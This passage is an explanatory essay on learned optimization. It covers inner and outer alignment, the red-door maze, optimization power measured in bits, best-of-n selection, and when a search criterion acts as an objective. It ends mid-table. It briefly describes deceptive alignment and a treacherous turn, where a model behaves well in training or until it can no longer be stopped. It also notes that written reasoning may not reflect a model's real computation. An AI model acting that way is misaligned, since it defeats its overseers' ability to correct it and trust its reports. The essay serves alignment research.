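# How the criterion of an internal search comes to act as an objective, and which criteria training favours

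## What is a search inside a trained system, and what is its criterion?

Machine learning produces computer programs without anyone writing out their rules by hand. Engineers choose a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a score for how well the network does on a set of examples. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the score is good. This score is the training objective. It is called "loss" when lower is better and "reward" when higher is better.

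This training procedure leaves open how the finished network arrives at its outputs. It might have learned a rule for each kind of situation. Or it might compare possibilities while it runs, such as routes through a building or moves in chess, and output the best one. In that case it has a standard for "best" that no engineer wrote. Researchers in learned optimization, a branch of AI safety, study what that standard is likely to be and what follows if it differs from the training objective.

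### Two searches and two criteria

A search here means any process that compares candidates by some criterion and keeps those that score well. For example, someone who looks for a flat by sorting a listings site by rent is running a search. The site is the generator, because it proposes the candidates, and rent is the criterion.

Training is a search over parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the usual method, gradient descent, with a ball on dark ground. For a network with only two parameters, the parameters are map coordinates and the height of the ground at each point is the loss J. A ball released at rest rolls downhill, even though nobody can see the terrain. It is allowed to roll a little, then stopped and released again. Each step replaces every parameter θ_i with θ_i − ε ∂J/∂θ_i, where the slope gives the direction and ε, the learning rate, scales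 the step. The ball ends up at a low point, though perhaps only the lowest one nearby. "Search" is a slightly loose word for this, because gradient descent never compares a list of finished candidates. It uses the slope to determine which neighbouring settings have a lower loss.

Any inner search happens later, when someone runs the trained network. Hanada gives a simple reason to think such a search is possible. Artificial neurons can act as logic gates, and logic gates suffice for any computer program, so a network can implement any such program. A route planner is a program, so some setting of a large enough network's parameters makes the network a route planner. Gradient descent might find that setting, but the argument from logic gates gives no reason to expect that it will.

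Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, and if it explicitly represents that function. Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They call training the "base optimizer" and its score the "base objective". A network that searches is a "mesa-optimizer" (mesa, from the Greek for "below", is the opposite of meta), and its criterion is the "mesa-objective". Plainer names for the two objectives are training objective and inner objective. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing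 the mesa-optimizer as a small agent inside the network, because it is the network itself, running a particular kind of algorithm.

Two lines of mathematics from their paper show how the searches nest:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the policy, the rule by which a network with parameters θ turns situations into actions. The lower line is the inner search, which picks the policy that does best by the inner objective O_mesa. The upper line is training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best by the training objective O_base. This is an idealization, since a real inner search will often miss the best policy. O_base scores the policy, so O_mesa affects the score only through the policy. Two networks with different inner objectives but the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score. Once training stops, O_base has no further effect,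 because the network's outputs then depend only on its parameters and its input.

### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy example. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is

O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise.

Now consider a different criterion:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise.

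As long as the doors are the only red things in the training mazes, these two formulas give the same number on every run. An agent whose internal search is for routes to doors and one whose search is for routes to red things both earn full reward, and more mazes of this kind would not distinguish them.

Then someone puts the agent into mazes with blue doors and a few red objects. An agent with the inner objective "reach a door" walks to the blue door. An agent with the inner objective "reach something red" still navigates efficiently, but to a red object, which earns nothing under the original reward. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the agent might instead fail to cope with the new mazes at all. That would be an ordinary failure of skill, and probably easy to spot.

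In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described a variant that separates the agent's skill from its target more clearly. The agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The larger size tests whether the agent can still solve mazes, and moving the arrow tests whether it is trying to reach the arrow or the end of the maze.

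Someone who watches only the training runs cannot tell the agents apart. The behavioural objective is the one an observer can infer from behaviour alone, and in the red-door mazes "door" and "red" fit that behaviour equally well. There might even be no inner objective. An agent could use a heuristic, a rule that leads from situation to action without comparing alternatives, such as following the left-hand wall until a red patch comes into view and then walking towards it. If the mazes are simple enough, this earns the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense; a brick's is to behave like a brick. So finding an objective that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system searches.

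The maze also helps to separate two problems that are easily confused. Suppose the builders wanted a robot that leads people out of burning buildings. Rewarding it for reaching doors is then a mistake, because some doors open onto cupboards. Outer alignment is the problem of closing this gap between what people intend and the training objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of autonomous driving, where the true objective is to "drive safely and comfortably" and nobody knows how to express all of that as a loss function. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and the inner objective, and a robot that searches for "red" instead of "door" is a failure of it. Fixing the cupboard problem requires a better reward. But if the builders did want a robot that reaches doors, the reward was right, and the training lacked a maze with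 a blue door in it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that some people use "inner misalignment" for any difference between the ideal solution and the one that training produces, even when the objective is flawless. By that standard, an image classifier that mislabels a single photograph is misaligned. Arguments about inner search need the narrower sense, which presupposes an inner objective that can differ from the training objective.

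### Where a search can sit

Many of the systems under discussion are language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes its input through its layers once. A search can therefore take place within a single pass, in the text the model writes on the way to an answer, or in ordinary software outside the model that samples several outputs and ranks them.

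A search inside a single pass through the network would be the hardest to see. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a reinforcement learning system whose designers built a tree search into the network's computation, and suggest that a network could learn a similar search without anyone designing it. The candidates and the criterion would then be unlabelled patterns of numbers in the layers, so researchers would have to find the criterion before they could read it.

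Something similar happens in models that reason through a series of hidden states without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks which answer to a multiple-choice question leads at each internal step. It counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, another then leads for at least three, and the model finishes on the later one. In one variant of the model, 32% of questions showed at least one reversal, and accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The switching was therefore not random, but its criterion is much less clear, because the measure of similarity came from the paper rather than the model, and only 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer. These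 models also take many internal steps per question, so the result is evidence about hidden search in general more than about search within one pass.

Written reasoning looks far easier to follow. Hanada asked the model DeepSeek-R1 for the price of an orange, given the price of apples, a mixed purchase and the change from $50. The model reached $6 in writing, rechecked the sums, and then set up two equations to see whether algebra gave the same result. One recent name for such behaviour is *societies of thought*, and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes a rubric for counting it. In the rubric, an answer verification is a passage that compares the current result with the target, and a backtrack is a passage that abandons one approach and returns to an earlier step.

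The criterion can't simply be copied out of this text, because the written check may not be the one that decided the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reviews several studies on this point. One used probes on the model's activations (its internal numbers) and found that models often commit to an answer early, and that much of the later text adds nothing to the computation. Another found that the text has less and less causal influence on the answer beyond 70–85% of its length. The text is therefore only evidence about the criterion, though sometimes good evidence.

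Search in outside software is different, because somebody had to write the ranking step. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, paired neural networks with a hand-programmed tree search during play. A simple scheme for language models is best-of-N, which *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as generating N candidate solutions and selecting the one with the highest reward. Majority voting is even simpler, and its criterion is how often an answer comes up.

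More elaborate schemes score the reasoning step by step. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the language model is the generator and a separate verifier supplies the criterion, an estimate V(y | x) of the probability that the chain of reasoning y is correct for the problem x. The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct given that the earlier steps are, and multiplies these estimates to get V. A search that ranks whole chains by V therefore places a chain with three step scores of 0.8 (V = 0.512) above one with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 (V = 0.405), even though two steps in the lower-ranked chain score higher.

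An engineer can read such a criterion directly only when the verifier is outside software that ranks by an explicit rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes symbolic verifiers, such as unit tests and proof checkers, from learned verifiers and hybrids of the two. A unit test is a few lines of code that anyone on the team can open. A learned reward model will score any answer, but it is another trained network, and what earns a high score is about as obscure as anything else in such a network.

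### From "daemons" to an argument in four steps

The worry predates the terms now used for it. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list why humans are not faithful servants of their genes, and whether people hoping to build a friendly higher intelligence could learn anything from that. In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, he recalls that the message went mostly unnoticed and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) probably reinvented the idea around 2016. *Optimization daemons*, an article on the website Arbital, dates from about then, according to the LessWrong Wiki page of the same name. The article used "daemon" for an optimizer that arises from heavy optimization pressure on some other system, and described humans as the daemons of natural selection. The wiki page also lists two posts on the subject that Jessica Taylor wrote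 at MIRI in February 2017.

Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace that word in 2019, partly because it carried human connotations. Their paper supplied definitions, named the special case of deceptive alignment (a network that behaves well in training so that training leaves its objective alone), and described its own conclusions as speculative. On AXRP two years later, Hubinger put the central thought briefly. Once a model selects from a large space of possibilities by some criterion, "that criterion has become an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

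1. A search compares many candidates and keeps few.
2. Its selection concentrates on one criterion.
3. That criterion therefore predicts what the system will do, also in situations that training never covered.
4. Training fixes the criterion only indirectly, by scoring outputs.

If all four hold, the content of the criterion matters for safety whether or not anyone meant the system to have an objective.

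These claims are not equally secure. The claim that a search compares candidates is nearly a definition, though it excludes every system that does not search. Concentration on the criterion, which is measurable in bits, needs a generator that offers something to choose from; software that samples three bad answers will return a bad answer. The argument depends most on the claim about prediction, and Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they assume it. They take search to provide enough structure for coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. The claim that training is indirect depends on where the search happens. It applies fully to a search that gradient descent has built into a network's layers, but not at all to a best-of-N program that ranks answers by unit tests, because an engineer wrote that criterion directly.

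## How does a search build up optimization power over its criterion?

There is a standard way to put a number on how strongly a search selects for its criterion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible results by the criterion. Count those that are at least as good as the result the search reached, divide by the number of all possible results, and take minus the base-two logarithm:

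OP(x) = −log₂ (possibilities at least as good as x ÷ all possibilities)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possibilities that are at least as good as the result. Suppose a search chooses among eight plans and returns the second best. Two of the eight plans, or 1/4, are at least as good as that one, so the search achieved 2 bits. Returning the best plan would have achieved 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst 0 bits, because every plan is at least as good as the worst.

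The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. A robot that picks one of 30 moves at each of four steps has 30⁴ = 810,000 plans to choose from. If exactly one is best and the robot finds it, it has achieved log₂ 810,000, or about 19.6 bits of optimization. Each step contributes about 4.9 bits, because a logarithm turns the multiplication of options into addition. Real problems can require many more bits. Yudkowsky points out that a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near a play as good as Shakespeare's, and finding the best of a trillion options is only about 40 bits.

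### Why the criterion has to stay the same

*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021), a post about recruiting, counts bits in the same way. A test that half the population passes provides one bit of search. Finding someone in the top 1/32 for writing takes five bits, all of them used on one skill. Finding someone above the median in both mathematics and writing takes about two bits, or slightly less, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

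A search optimizes a criterion much more strongly when all its bits of selection go to that criterion than when they are divided among several. Suppose a search halves a very large pool of candidates ten times. If every round keeps the better half of the remaining candidates by the same criterion, the survivors are the top 1/1,024 on that criterion. Now suppose each round uses a different criterion, the ten criteria are independent, and the pass mark is always the median of the original pool. About one candidate in 1,024 still survives, but a survivor is guaranteed only to be in the better half on each criterion, which is one bit on each. Its chance of being in the top 1/1,024 on any particular criterion is only 1 in 512.

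Both procedures throw out the same share of the pool. If the qualities follow a bell curve, the candidates chosen by the single criterion average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on one quality, while those chosen by the ten criteria average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on each of ten qualities.

When criteria conflict, later rounds can undo the work of earlier ones. Suppose a search keeps the taller half of a crowd, then the shorter half of those who remain, and continues alternating for ten rounds. The few people left are all about two-thirds of the way up the height ranking. About a third of the original crowd is taller than they are, so the search has applied about 1.6 bits of optimization power to finding tall people.

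These people do have something in common, which is that they are close to the two-thirds mark. If we rank people by closeness to that mark, the procedure achieves about ten bits. In the same way, "passes all ten tests" is itself a criterion, and the ten-test procedure achieves ten bits on it. A fixed bundle of tests therefore counts as one constant criterion, however long the list. Bits fail to build up when the criterion changes from one round, or one run, to the next without any pattern.

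The objection also shows that nobody should choose the criterion after seeing the outcome. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then adopts "exactly this sequence" as the criterion, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's answer is that stating what a system selects for, and how powerfully, should save more words in describing its results than the statement itself uses. A criterion that merely repeats the coin's sequence fails this test because it saves no words.

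### What happens to the qualities that nobody ranks by

A search can also change qualities that play no part in its criterion. Evolutionary biologists have a formula for this, Price's equation. Its selection part, as *The Price Equation Program* (2018) gives it for the case where the candidates themselves do not change, is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is any quality of the candidates, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. The fitness w is a candidate's share of places after selection divided by its share before. If a search keeps half the candidates, w is 2 for each one it keeps and 0 for each one it drops. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when w and z tend to be high together and zero when they are unrelated.

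Four flats have rents of $600, $700, $800 and $900 and sizes of 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres. Keeping the two cheapest lowers the average size from 45 to 35, although size was not a criterion. Here w is 2 for each flat kept and 0 for the others, so the covariance of w and size is −10, which equals the change in average size. If the same flats are on floors 5, 3, 4 and 4, the average floor stays at 4 after the selection, because the covariance of w and floor is zero.

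The floors also show that zero covariance preserves only the average. The two remaining flats are on floors 5 and 3, so the spread has changed. Only a quality fully independent of the criterion keeps its whole distribution, apart from chance variation in a small sample.

In all other cases, the correlation sets the size of the effect. If the criterion and a quality follow bell curves, keeping the top 1/1,024 on the criterion raises the quality by about 1.7 standard deviations when their correlation is 0.5, and by about 0.3 when it is 0.1. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) stresses that the equation is an identity and makes no prediction by itself. A prediction requires knowing the covariance in the actual pool, and another pool may have a different one. This difference matters a good deal when the criterion is only a proxy for what people want.

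### The best-of-n formula

For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-reward answer out of n, there is a simple formula for the amount of selection. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) measures it by the KL divergence between the answers with selection and the answers without it. To compute this, take an answer that the selection returns, work out how many times likelier the selection has made it, take the logarithm, and average over all such answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The formula is

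KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let F be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For that answer to win, one of the n samples has to be that answer and the other n − 1 have to score lower. Best-of-n therefore makes the answer n·F^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single sample, a ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln F. Among winners, ln F averages −1/n, which gives the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

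For n = 1,024, the KL divergence is about 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. If the software instead kept drawing until it got an answer from the top 1/1,024 of what the model can produce, the divergence would be exactly ten bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Best-of-n falls short of that by (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.4 bits, because its answer does not always come from that top slice. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,024 samples falls in it.

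Yudkowsky's measure gives yet another figure for the winner of 1,024 samples, an average of 10.8 bits. It also gives a single random sample, with no selection, an average of 1.4 bits, because a random answer usually beats some of the others. KL divergence is zero in that case, so the two measures' figures are not interchangeable, even though both are in bits.

The formula grows slowly, with each doubling of n adding only about one bit. Best-of-64 comes to only 3.2 nats, yet WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, did better with it than with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, and it typically used reinforcement learning to go that far.

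*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact for language models, is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is exact when scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output almost every time, so further samples change very little. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (one bit), while the formula keeps growing with n and gives 8.6 bits at n = 1,024.

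They also showed that the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no single output has a probability above δ. At n = 1,024, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if δ is below about one in 200 million. Long answers often meet this condition because a model can word them in many ways, but short ones, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, do not.

Their bound assumes that no two outputs have the same reward, but pass/fail tests have a similar limit. Suppose half of a model's programs pass a unit test and the software picks at random among those that pass. The test then supplies at most one bit, whether the software draws ten programs or ten thousand.

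### Where the bits come from

The best-of-n formula takes the generator as given and counts only what the ranking adds. But a generator that proposes sensible candidates has already done much of the work. Let b be the chance that a blind random pick does as well as the final result, and g the chance that a single proposal from the generator does. The total then splits in two:

log₂(1/b) = log₂(g/b) + log₂(1/g)

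The first term on the right is the generator's contribution, and the second is what remains for evaluation by the criterion.

In the example of the robot with 810,000 plans, suppose training has taught the generator to propose only three moves at each step, each equally often, and the best move is always among them. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 plans, so the generator has supplied 13.3 of the 19.6 bits, and evaluation has to supply only the other 6.3. If the generator proposed the best plan half the time, evaluation would have to supply just one bit.

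*Searching for Search* (2022), a post about how to look for search inside neural networks, describes further sources of bits, including compression of the search space. Chess masters remember a position by grouping pieces into familiar structures, such as a common pawn formation, so they keep track of far fewer things than beginners do. Their advantage disappears on boards with randomly placed pieces. The compression works because it leaves out arrangements that hardly ever occur in real games, so a generator that works with such groupings proposes few of these arrangements.

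A search can also gain optimization power from constraints. A chess player who notices a threat can discard every plan that fails to deal with it, without examining those plans one by one. The player is then searching through threats rather than moves, so a researcher who looked only for a list of candidate moves might miss the search.

Breaking a problem into parts saves even more evaluation. If the robot's criterion is a sum of separate scores for the four steps, and no move affects the later scores, the robot can pick the best move at each step. That takes 30 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 120 evaluations instead of 810,000 and finds the same plan. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* notes that plain selection, without such shortcuts, requires about 2^k candidates for k bits, so testing all of the world's roughly ten billion people would yield only about 33 bits.

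Training can also move bits of optimization from evaluation into the generator. Beirami and colleagues mention that the makers of the language model Llama 2 used best-of-n answers to train the model further. After such training, a single sample can be about as good as the best of many samples was before, because the generator has learned from answers already selected by reward.

The criterion may therefore explain only part of what a search achieves. A well-trained generator may supply most of the bits of optimization, so that the criterion only picks among proposals that are all fairly good. To predict what such a system will do, we need to know both what its generator proposes and how its criterion ranks the proposals.

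But a small number of bits can still decide something important. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a long-distance trip. Nearly every successful plan involves booking a flight and getting to the airport. Those constraints rule out a huge number of plans without narrowing down the destination. Choosing one of 1,000 destinations takes only about ten bits.

### Problems with the measure

Every figure in bits depends on a baseline, meaning which possibilities are counted and how likely each would be without the search. If the robot had 30 extra, useless moves at each step, it would have 60⁴ plans, nearly 13 million. Finding the same best plan would then be worth 23.6 bits instead of 19.6, even though the robot would be no better at planning.

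Yudkowsky built this dependence into the definition, which assumes some measure of how likely the outcomes are without optimization. He also noted that people tend to set the baseline by their own abilities, so they give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it.

*Meaning & Agency* (2023) raises a harder problem in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023). Suppose a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, you compare the result with a drive that turns at random at every junction. But you never expected a random drive, so to construct this baseline you have to set aside what you know about the driver's skill and keep all your other beliefs. The essay expresses doubt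 that there is a general way to do this without first identifying the agent.

The difficulty doesn't arise with best-of-n, because anyone can run the generator without the ranking. To do the same for a search inside a network's layers, researchers would first have to find the generator and separate it from the rest.

Another complaint, made by Stuart Armstrong in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), is that the measure ignores how much better a result is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. A commenter replied that this is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits add almost nothing.

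The complaint is stronger when results are uncertain. *Optimisation Measures* gives a case with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the 3 has a higher expected value than a coin flip between 0 and 4, which is worth 2 on average. Yet the safe action scores 0.58 bits and the coin flip 0.79, because the measure uses only the ranking of the outcomes.

One proposed repair weights each outcome by how far its value lies above that of the worst outcome. If eight equally likely outcomes have values from 0 to 7, the second best then scores 1.1 bits instead of 2. Adding a ninth outcome with a value of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score back to almost exactly 2 bits. *Optimisation Measures* rejects the repair because it is sensitive to such outcomes. The paper describes them as pushing the score arbitrarily low, but that does not follow from its formula.

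The same post lists six conditions that a measure based on values should meet. For example, an action that leaves the expected value unchanged should score zero, and the score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its parts. The post then proves that only rescaled versions of expected value meet all six, so such a measure would probably give us little new information.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the condition about averages. It measures the smallest change to the default probabilities, in KL divergence, that would achieve an expected value at least as high. An action that changes a lot but gains little therefore gets little credit. A commenter questioned whether this is desirable. Robbing someone and getting away with it may earn less than a menial job, but it does not obviously take less optimization power. The answer depends on whether the goal is to measure how hard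 a result is to achieve or how good it is.

The measure also leaves out how much computation a search uses. Given enough time, a program that tries every possibility gets the highest possible score. Commenters on Armstrong's post argued about how serious this is. Armstrong replied that computation counts indirectly, because a system that runs out of time before it finds anything achieves nothing. His reply works for scoring a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, but not for scoring an algorithm on its own.

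Another commenter compared two problems. One is to find the number y that makes x + y equal z, which takes a single subtraction. The other is to find values for the variables that make a long logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A random guess can have the same chance of success in both, so solving either would count as the same number of bits of optimization power.

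A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested distinguishing a search's power, which is how unlikely the result would be without the search, from its effort, which is how much computation the search spends on getting it. Power is more useful for predicting what a system will bring about. Effort matters for judging whether a network with a fixed number of layers could carry out the search at all.

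## When does a search criterion play the role of an objective?

Bits of optimization measure how strongly a search selects for its criterion, but not whether that criterion is the objective of the system running the search. To judge one of its own moves, a chess program has to work out how the opponent would reply, so at every other level of its search it selects the move that is worst for itself. Roughly half of its selections therefore follow the criterion "good for the opponent", yet the program does not have the objective of losing, because it uses the opponent's best replies only as predictions.

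### Four questions about a criterion

Getting from "the system selects by C" to "the system has C as its objective" takes more than a search. It depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the search use the same criterion across situations?
2. Does the selected candidate drive what the system does?
3. If someone changes the criterion, does the outcome change to match?
4. Is the criterion about effects in the world, or about something internal, such as the next subproblem?

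A delivery robot plans routes on a stored map and ranks them by travel time. If it instead ranked them by travel time on one trip, by shade on the next and by the number of left turns on the one after, with no pattern to the changes, it would still be searching on every trip. But its choices would not consistently favour any one thing, and knowing the criterion for one trip would not help anyone predict what it would do on the next. If the changes follow a rule, such as ranking by speed during the day and by quietness at night, the robot's objective is the whole rule.

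If a technician connects the robot's wheels to an older program that follows a painted line, the planner may still work perfectly, but its criterion describes only a calculation inside the robot, not what the robot does. Prediction can produce subtler cases. A language model that continues the record of a grandmaster's game might search for a strong move and output it, because a grandmaster would probably have played it. In the record of a beginner's game, the same model might output a blunder. The search affects what the model writes, but playing strong moves is not the model's objective.

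An engineer can test a criterion's role by changing it. If she replaces "travel time" with "distance from schools" and the robot keeps to its old routes, the criterion may have had no effect, because the generator only ever proposed one route. Or she may have changed only part of what steers the search. A*, a standard route-finding method, extends the most promising partial route first, judging promise by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If that estimate suits only the old destination, a search for a new one will explore the wrong streets and may run out of time. A criterion that had no effect was never the robot's objective, but one that works together with a specialized estimate was part of an objective, and the engineer has to change both.

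Finally, the robot might run a separate search to decide which parts of the map to load, keeping those that take up the least memory. This criterion could be the same on every trip, take effect every time and respond to any change an engineer makes. But it measures only memory use, not where the parcels end up. A badly loaded map might still cause strange detours, but the search would not have selected those detours for their effects.

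### From the bottle cap to the chess program

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects that the definition Hubinger and colleagues use to exclude the bottle cap also excludes much more capable systems. He divides optimization into two clusters, selection and control. A selection process can try many candidates and get a score for each, and only its final output matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, acts in the world and gets only one path through it, so every step matters.

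The table compares four of his examples. The last column applies the test of changing the target.

| System | Does it compare candidates as it runs? | Where is its target? | What does a new target do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Only in the designer's plans | The cap has no setting to change |
| Thermostat | No | In a stored temperature | The room warms or cools to the new setting |
| Guided missile | Probably not; it likely uses formulas | In a simple model that tracks the target's position | The missile steers towards the new position |
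| Chess program | Yes, a great many moves | In the rules that score positions | The program plays for the new result, if the rest of its search suits it |

The thermostat does surprisingly well on the four questions. Its set temperature stays the same from day to day and determines when the heating runs, and changing it changes the room's temperature. It also appears to be about the world, but strictly it is about a sensor reading. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the room goes cold while the reading stays at 20°C. A commenter on a related post recalls the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that the same thermostat could regulate the water level in a tub or the speed of a car, depending on what it is connected to.

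So a target can play much of the role of an objective without any search, and it need not be stored in one place. Demski imagines thermostat-like devices with many sensors and many ways to make corrections, in which no single part represents the target. He counts plants as very complex examples.

Search widens the range of means a system can use. If a window is open, a thermostat keeps the heating on, because it has no other response. A robot that searches for a plan to warm the room might close the window, even if nobody had programmed or rewarded that action. The chess program has this advantage too. It is a controller during a game, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by search. According to Demski, putting search inside a controller is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers.

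He nevertheless thinks that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program. In his view, a trained system without any internal search could still steer powerfully towards a bad result, though it would be unlikely to do so through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. He adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident about this.

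### Success on the map and success in the world

A controller that contains a search usually has a model of its surroundings, and the search looks for plans that do well in that model. Demski therefore distinguishes how well the chosen plan does in the model from how well it does in reality, which is limited by the quality of the model.

Suppose the delivery robot's map shows a bridge that a flood has destroyed. The robot compares a huge number of routes and picks the one with the shortest travel time on the map, which crosses the bridge. It gets as far as the riverbank and delivers nothing, so even a slow detour would have been better. A stronger search wouldn't help, since it would only pick the bridge route more reliably.

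John Wentworth develops this point in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* with the example of a pile of rocks. The task is to find the heaviest rock that does not outweigh a reference weight. One way is to compare each rock with the reference weight on a balance, discard it if it is too heavy, and otherwise compare it with the heaviest acceptable rock so far. Another way is to weigh every rock first, enter the numbers in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there. The algorithm is identical, but the spreadsheet introduces new sources of error. The scale may drift, the numbers may be too coarse, an entry may be corrupt, or the rocks may be unlabelled, which makes the chosen one hard to find again.

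In return, we can use the spreadsheet to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the weighing began, such as which rock is lightest or which set of rocks adds up to a given weight. A search on a map is easier to redirect for the same reason, because we can apply a new criterion to the old map. But the map has to record whatever the new criterion is about. As a commenter pointed out, a table of weights doesn't help in finding the most beautiful rock.

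To predict where a system will end up, we therefore need to know both its criterion and whether its map is accurate in the places that affect the ranking. Someone who knew that the robot ranks routes by travel time, but not that its map was out of date, would have expected the parcel to arrive.

### A definition that doesn't mention search

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without reference to search, as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must continue to do so when something disturbs it along the way.

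Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed this way. Flint's basin of attraction includes every number the computer can store, which is too broad, because a guess of −3 leads the program to −1.414.

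The definition works sensibly in several awkward cases. A bottle cap does not meet it, because a drop of water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Neither does a satellite, because a push permanently changes its orbit. A tree does meet it, because it keeps growing towards full size after someone cuts off a branch. A ball rolling into a valley also meets it, but only weakly. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the whole system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

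Flint also asks about a system's retargetability, meaning how easily a tiny change can give it a different target. This closely matches the question about changing the criterion. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. Someone would have to edit the DNA in all of a tree's cells to make it grow leaves of another shape.

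Flint's account is a serious alternative to the search-based one because it covers controllers without requiring a definition of search. It also avoids some bad questions. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that often no particular part does the optimizing.

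But the account describes the agent only from the outside, and the same behaviour can fit more than one objective. In the red-door mazes, moving the agent or blocking a corridor would test how robustly it reaches the door, but would not show whether it will head for doors or for red objects once the doors are blue.

Neither account covers every case that the other does. A tree converges on a target without searching, and the robot with the outdated map searches but doesn't get its parcel delivered. Some optimization also has no path to disturb. For example, a program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving one equation, without making a series of guesses.

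### When the search belongs to something else

A route planner on a phone runs the same search for every user, but each user enters a different destination, so it would be odd to call any one destination the planner's own objective. In a trained system, another part of the network could supply the search criterion, as the user does here. It might give a general search routine a subproblem, such as finding the shortest way to the lift, act on the result and then set the next subproblem. Each criterion would be used only for its own subproblem, and none would be the system's objective.

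One reply is to look for the outermost search, the one that no other search calls. If that search chooses subproblems because they lead to plans that score well by a constant criterion, then that criterion is the objective, and the temporary criteria serve it. This reply works only if there is a search at the top. Learned rules could set the subproblems instead, such as "if the lift is far away, look for stairs". The system might still pursue something quite consistently, but reading the search routine's criterion wouldn't reveal what it was. Replacing that criterion would affect at most one subproblem, and the rules would then set the next one as before.

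In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson tries to define search broadly enough to cover its many forms, but calls the resulting definition useless for finding search in a network because it is far too broad. It has to cover searches that work forwards from actions, backwards from good outcomes, or from points in between, such as a bottleneck in a maze. These searches can consider options singly or in groups, and can merge, split, modify or reorder them.

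One item on Hudson's list is especially damaging to the idea of a search criterion as an objective. A search can compare options without giving them scores, and these comparisons need not fit together into one ranking. Suppose the delivery robot prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of three counts:

| Route | Speed | Energy use | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
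| B | worst | best | middle |
| C | middle | worst | best |

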